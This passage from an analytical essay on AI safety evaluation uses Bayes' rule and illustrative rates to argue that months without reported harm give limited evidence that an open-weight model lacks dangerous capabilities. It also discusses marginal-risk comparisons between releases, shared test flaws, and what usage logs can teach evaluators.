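Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Because they knew how many conversations they had searched, they could conclude that any new kind they missed probably occurred in fewer than one reply in 35,000, provided that their search catches anything that appears at least ten times.

The developer of an open-weight model may hear of no new dangerous capabilities without knowing how many people tried to find them. Months without known harm therefore don't establish that the model is probably safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the lack of reports should raise confidence in the model's safety.

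If 100 of 1,000 released models have a dangerous capability that their testers missed, each model starts with a 10% chance of being one of the 100. At a total discovery rate of 0.65 per month, the invented figure for a hosted model in the delay calculation, about 98 of the 100 misses are discovered within six months. That leaves 2 misses among the 902 models with no reported discovery, or about 0.2%. At 0.25 per month, the figure for an open-weight model with doubled research, 22 misses remain among 922 models, or about 2.4%.

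But nobody knows the discovery rate for a real model. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.02 per month, where the lower rate applies to a capability that almost nobody tests. After six months, 11 of the 50 missed capabilities that are easier to find and 44 of the 50 harder ones remain undiscovered. The chance that a model with no reported discovery has a missed capability is then about 5.8%.

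In general, if *p* is the starting probability of a miss and *s* is the chance that a real miss stays hidden for the whole period, the probability of a miss after silence is *ps*/(*ps* + 1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to the same illustrative rates.

| Discovery rate per month | Chance that a real miss stays hidden for six months | Probability of a miss after six months | After twelve months |
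|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 or 0.02, equally likely | 56% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Silence is some evidence of safety in every row. But when the rate is uncertain, waiting longer helps less and less, because the remaining misses are mostly hard to find. In the last row, about four-fifths of the misses that remain after six silent months are the harder-to-find kind.

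These figures also apply only if no route to discovery has turned up the capability. "No known harm" refers only to incidents. At the invented rate of 0.05 incidents per month, six months without a traced incident would lower the probability of a missed capability from 10% to just 7.6%. Someone, such as a government institute, may also have found the capability and kept it private, in which case the public would wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

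Even at the starting figure of 10%, a model is "probably safe" on the day of its release. A 5.8% chance may be tolerable for router exploits, but hardly for help engineering a pandemic virus.

### How a miss spreads to later releases

A long period with no reports of a dangerous capability can also influence decisions about other models. Developers often judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Tse and colleagues write that a new model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. This reasoning works if the developer knows what existing models can do.

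OpenAI relied partly on such a comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave added harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. On most of their biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss when neither model could browse the web. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

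Suppose the biology tests missed a dangerous capability. If all the models had it, gpt-oss would add little risk beyond the others, but only because the others were already dangerous. If only gpt-oss had it, the comparison would wrongly show no difference. Because the evaluators used the same tests on every model, comparing the scores could not reveal either mistake.

There is no evidence that this happened. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with human experts and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, so the study did not rest on this comparison alone. They acknowledge that they did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open-weight models and so underestimated what those models could do. This error makes their conclusion more cautious, because it probably led them to overestimate what gpt-oss added.

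Other developers reason in the same way. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, outside testers of the company's Inkling models found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to see what others might turn the models into. The next developer can now include Inkling among the existing models it compares against, so any dangerous capability that Inkling's testers missed would become part of the baseline.

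After a few such releases, five models that all passed and caused no known harm may not be five independent pieces of evidence, because the same flaw in the test could affect them all. Suppose all five have a certain capability and the test has a 10% chance of missing it in each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all five is one in 100,000. If a shared flaw means the test misses the capability in all five models or in none, the chance is still 10%.

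Many of the models available for comparison may have had little suitable testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It found that only one family followed all four of the approaches it recommends, and most followed none. That standard is the paper's own, and developers may have run tests they didn't publish.

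Comparing a new model with earlier ones can mislead even when the tests cover every relevant capability. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the last on a test with a margin of error of several points, as some of OpenAI's tests had. Every developer can truthfully report no clear difference from the previous model, yet after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points.

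Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release. Reviewers would notice the 30 points, but they would miss a capability that the test can't detect unless they also had usage records or results from a stronger test.

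### Other ways to learn

Evaluators can learn from how people use hosted models, and some of what they learn also applies to open-weight models, especially about test design. If a host sees in its logs that customers connect debugging tools to a model, any developer that hears about it can connect such tools in its own tests.

To measure how well forecasts work without recent private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

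An open-weight developer could therefore make rough forecasts without any logs of its own, but it could not measure their errors as Williams and colleagues did, by comparing the forecasts with real rates from ChatGPT. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its conversations came from OpenAI's models. Any false-negative rate measured on a hosted model also leaves out the copies of an open-weight model that people have trained further.

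One advantage of open weights is that they stay fixed. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that a company may update a hosted model without documenting the change, and then nobody outside the company can replicate an earlier study.

With fixed weights, evaluators could estimate a test's false-negative rate by experiment. They would run the ordinary test first, then spend months on the same model with better tools, more attempts and further training. If the longer study found 50 capabilities and the ordinary test had found only 40 of them, it missed 20%. They could also remove the debugging tool and see whether the router exploits stopped working. Isolating one tool's effect from logs is harder because users also differ in skill, prompts and persistence.

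This estimate would leave out anything that both tests missed, but thousands of customers might try tasks that neither team had thought of. Developers of hosted models can run the same experiments on versions they have kept, so open weights mainly help outsiders, who seem to have run few of them so far. Outsiders also can't repeat the original training from the weights alone, as Tse and colleagues note, so they may learn that a test missed a capability without learning how the model acquired it.

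Defenders of open weights can also argue that hosts publish little of what they learn. Anthropic's published misuse cases, for example, include almost no comparisons with earlier tests, so other evaluators can't use them to estimate how often those tests fail. If companies keep such lessons to themselves, the rest of the field loses little when another developer gives up usage logs by releasing its weights.

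This is a good reply to the claim that evaluators everywhere learn from hosting. OpenAI's simulation study is a partial exception, because Williams and colleagues published their forecasts, the real rates and their worst errors, though not the private conversations. The reply is weaker for the open-weight developer itself, which could have used its own logs to improve its next tests without telling anyone.

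Hosts could also share more data than they do. For each dangerous task that testers had concluded a model could not do, a host could publish the number of attempts and successes in its logs without releasing any conversations, though it would have to withhold details that might help attackers. An open-weight developer could publish only the numbers of attempts and successes by customers of its own hosted service.
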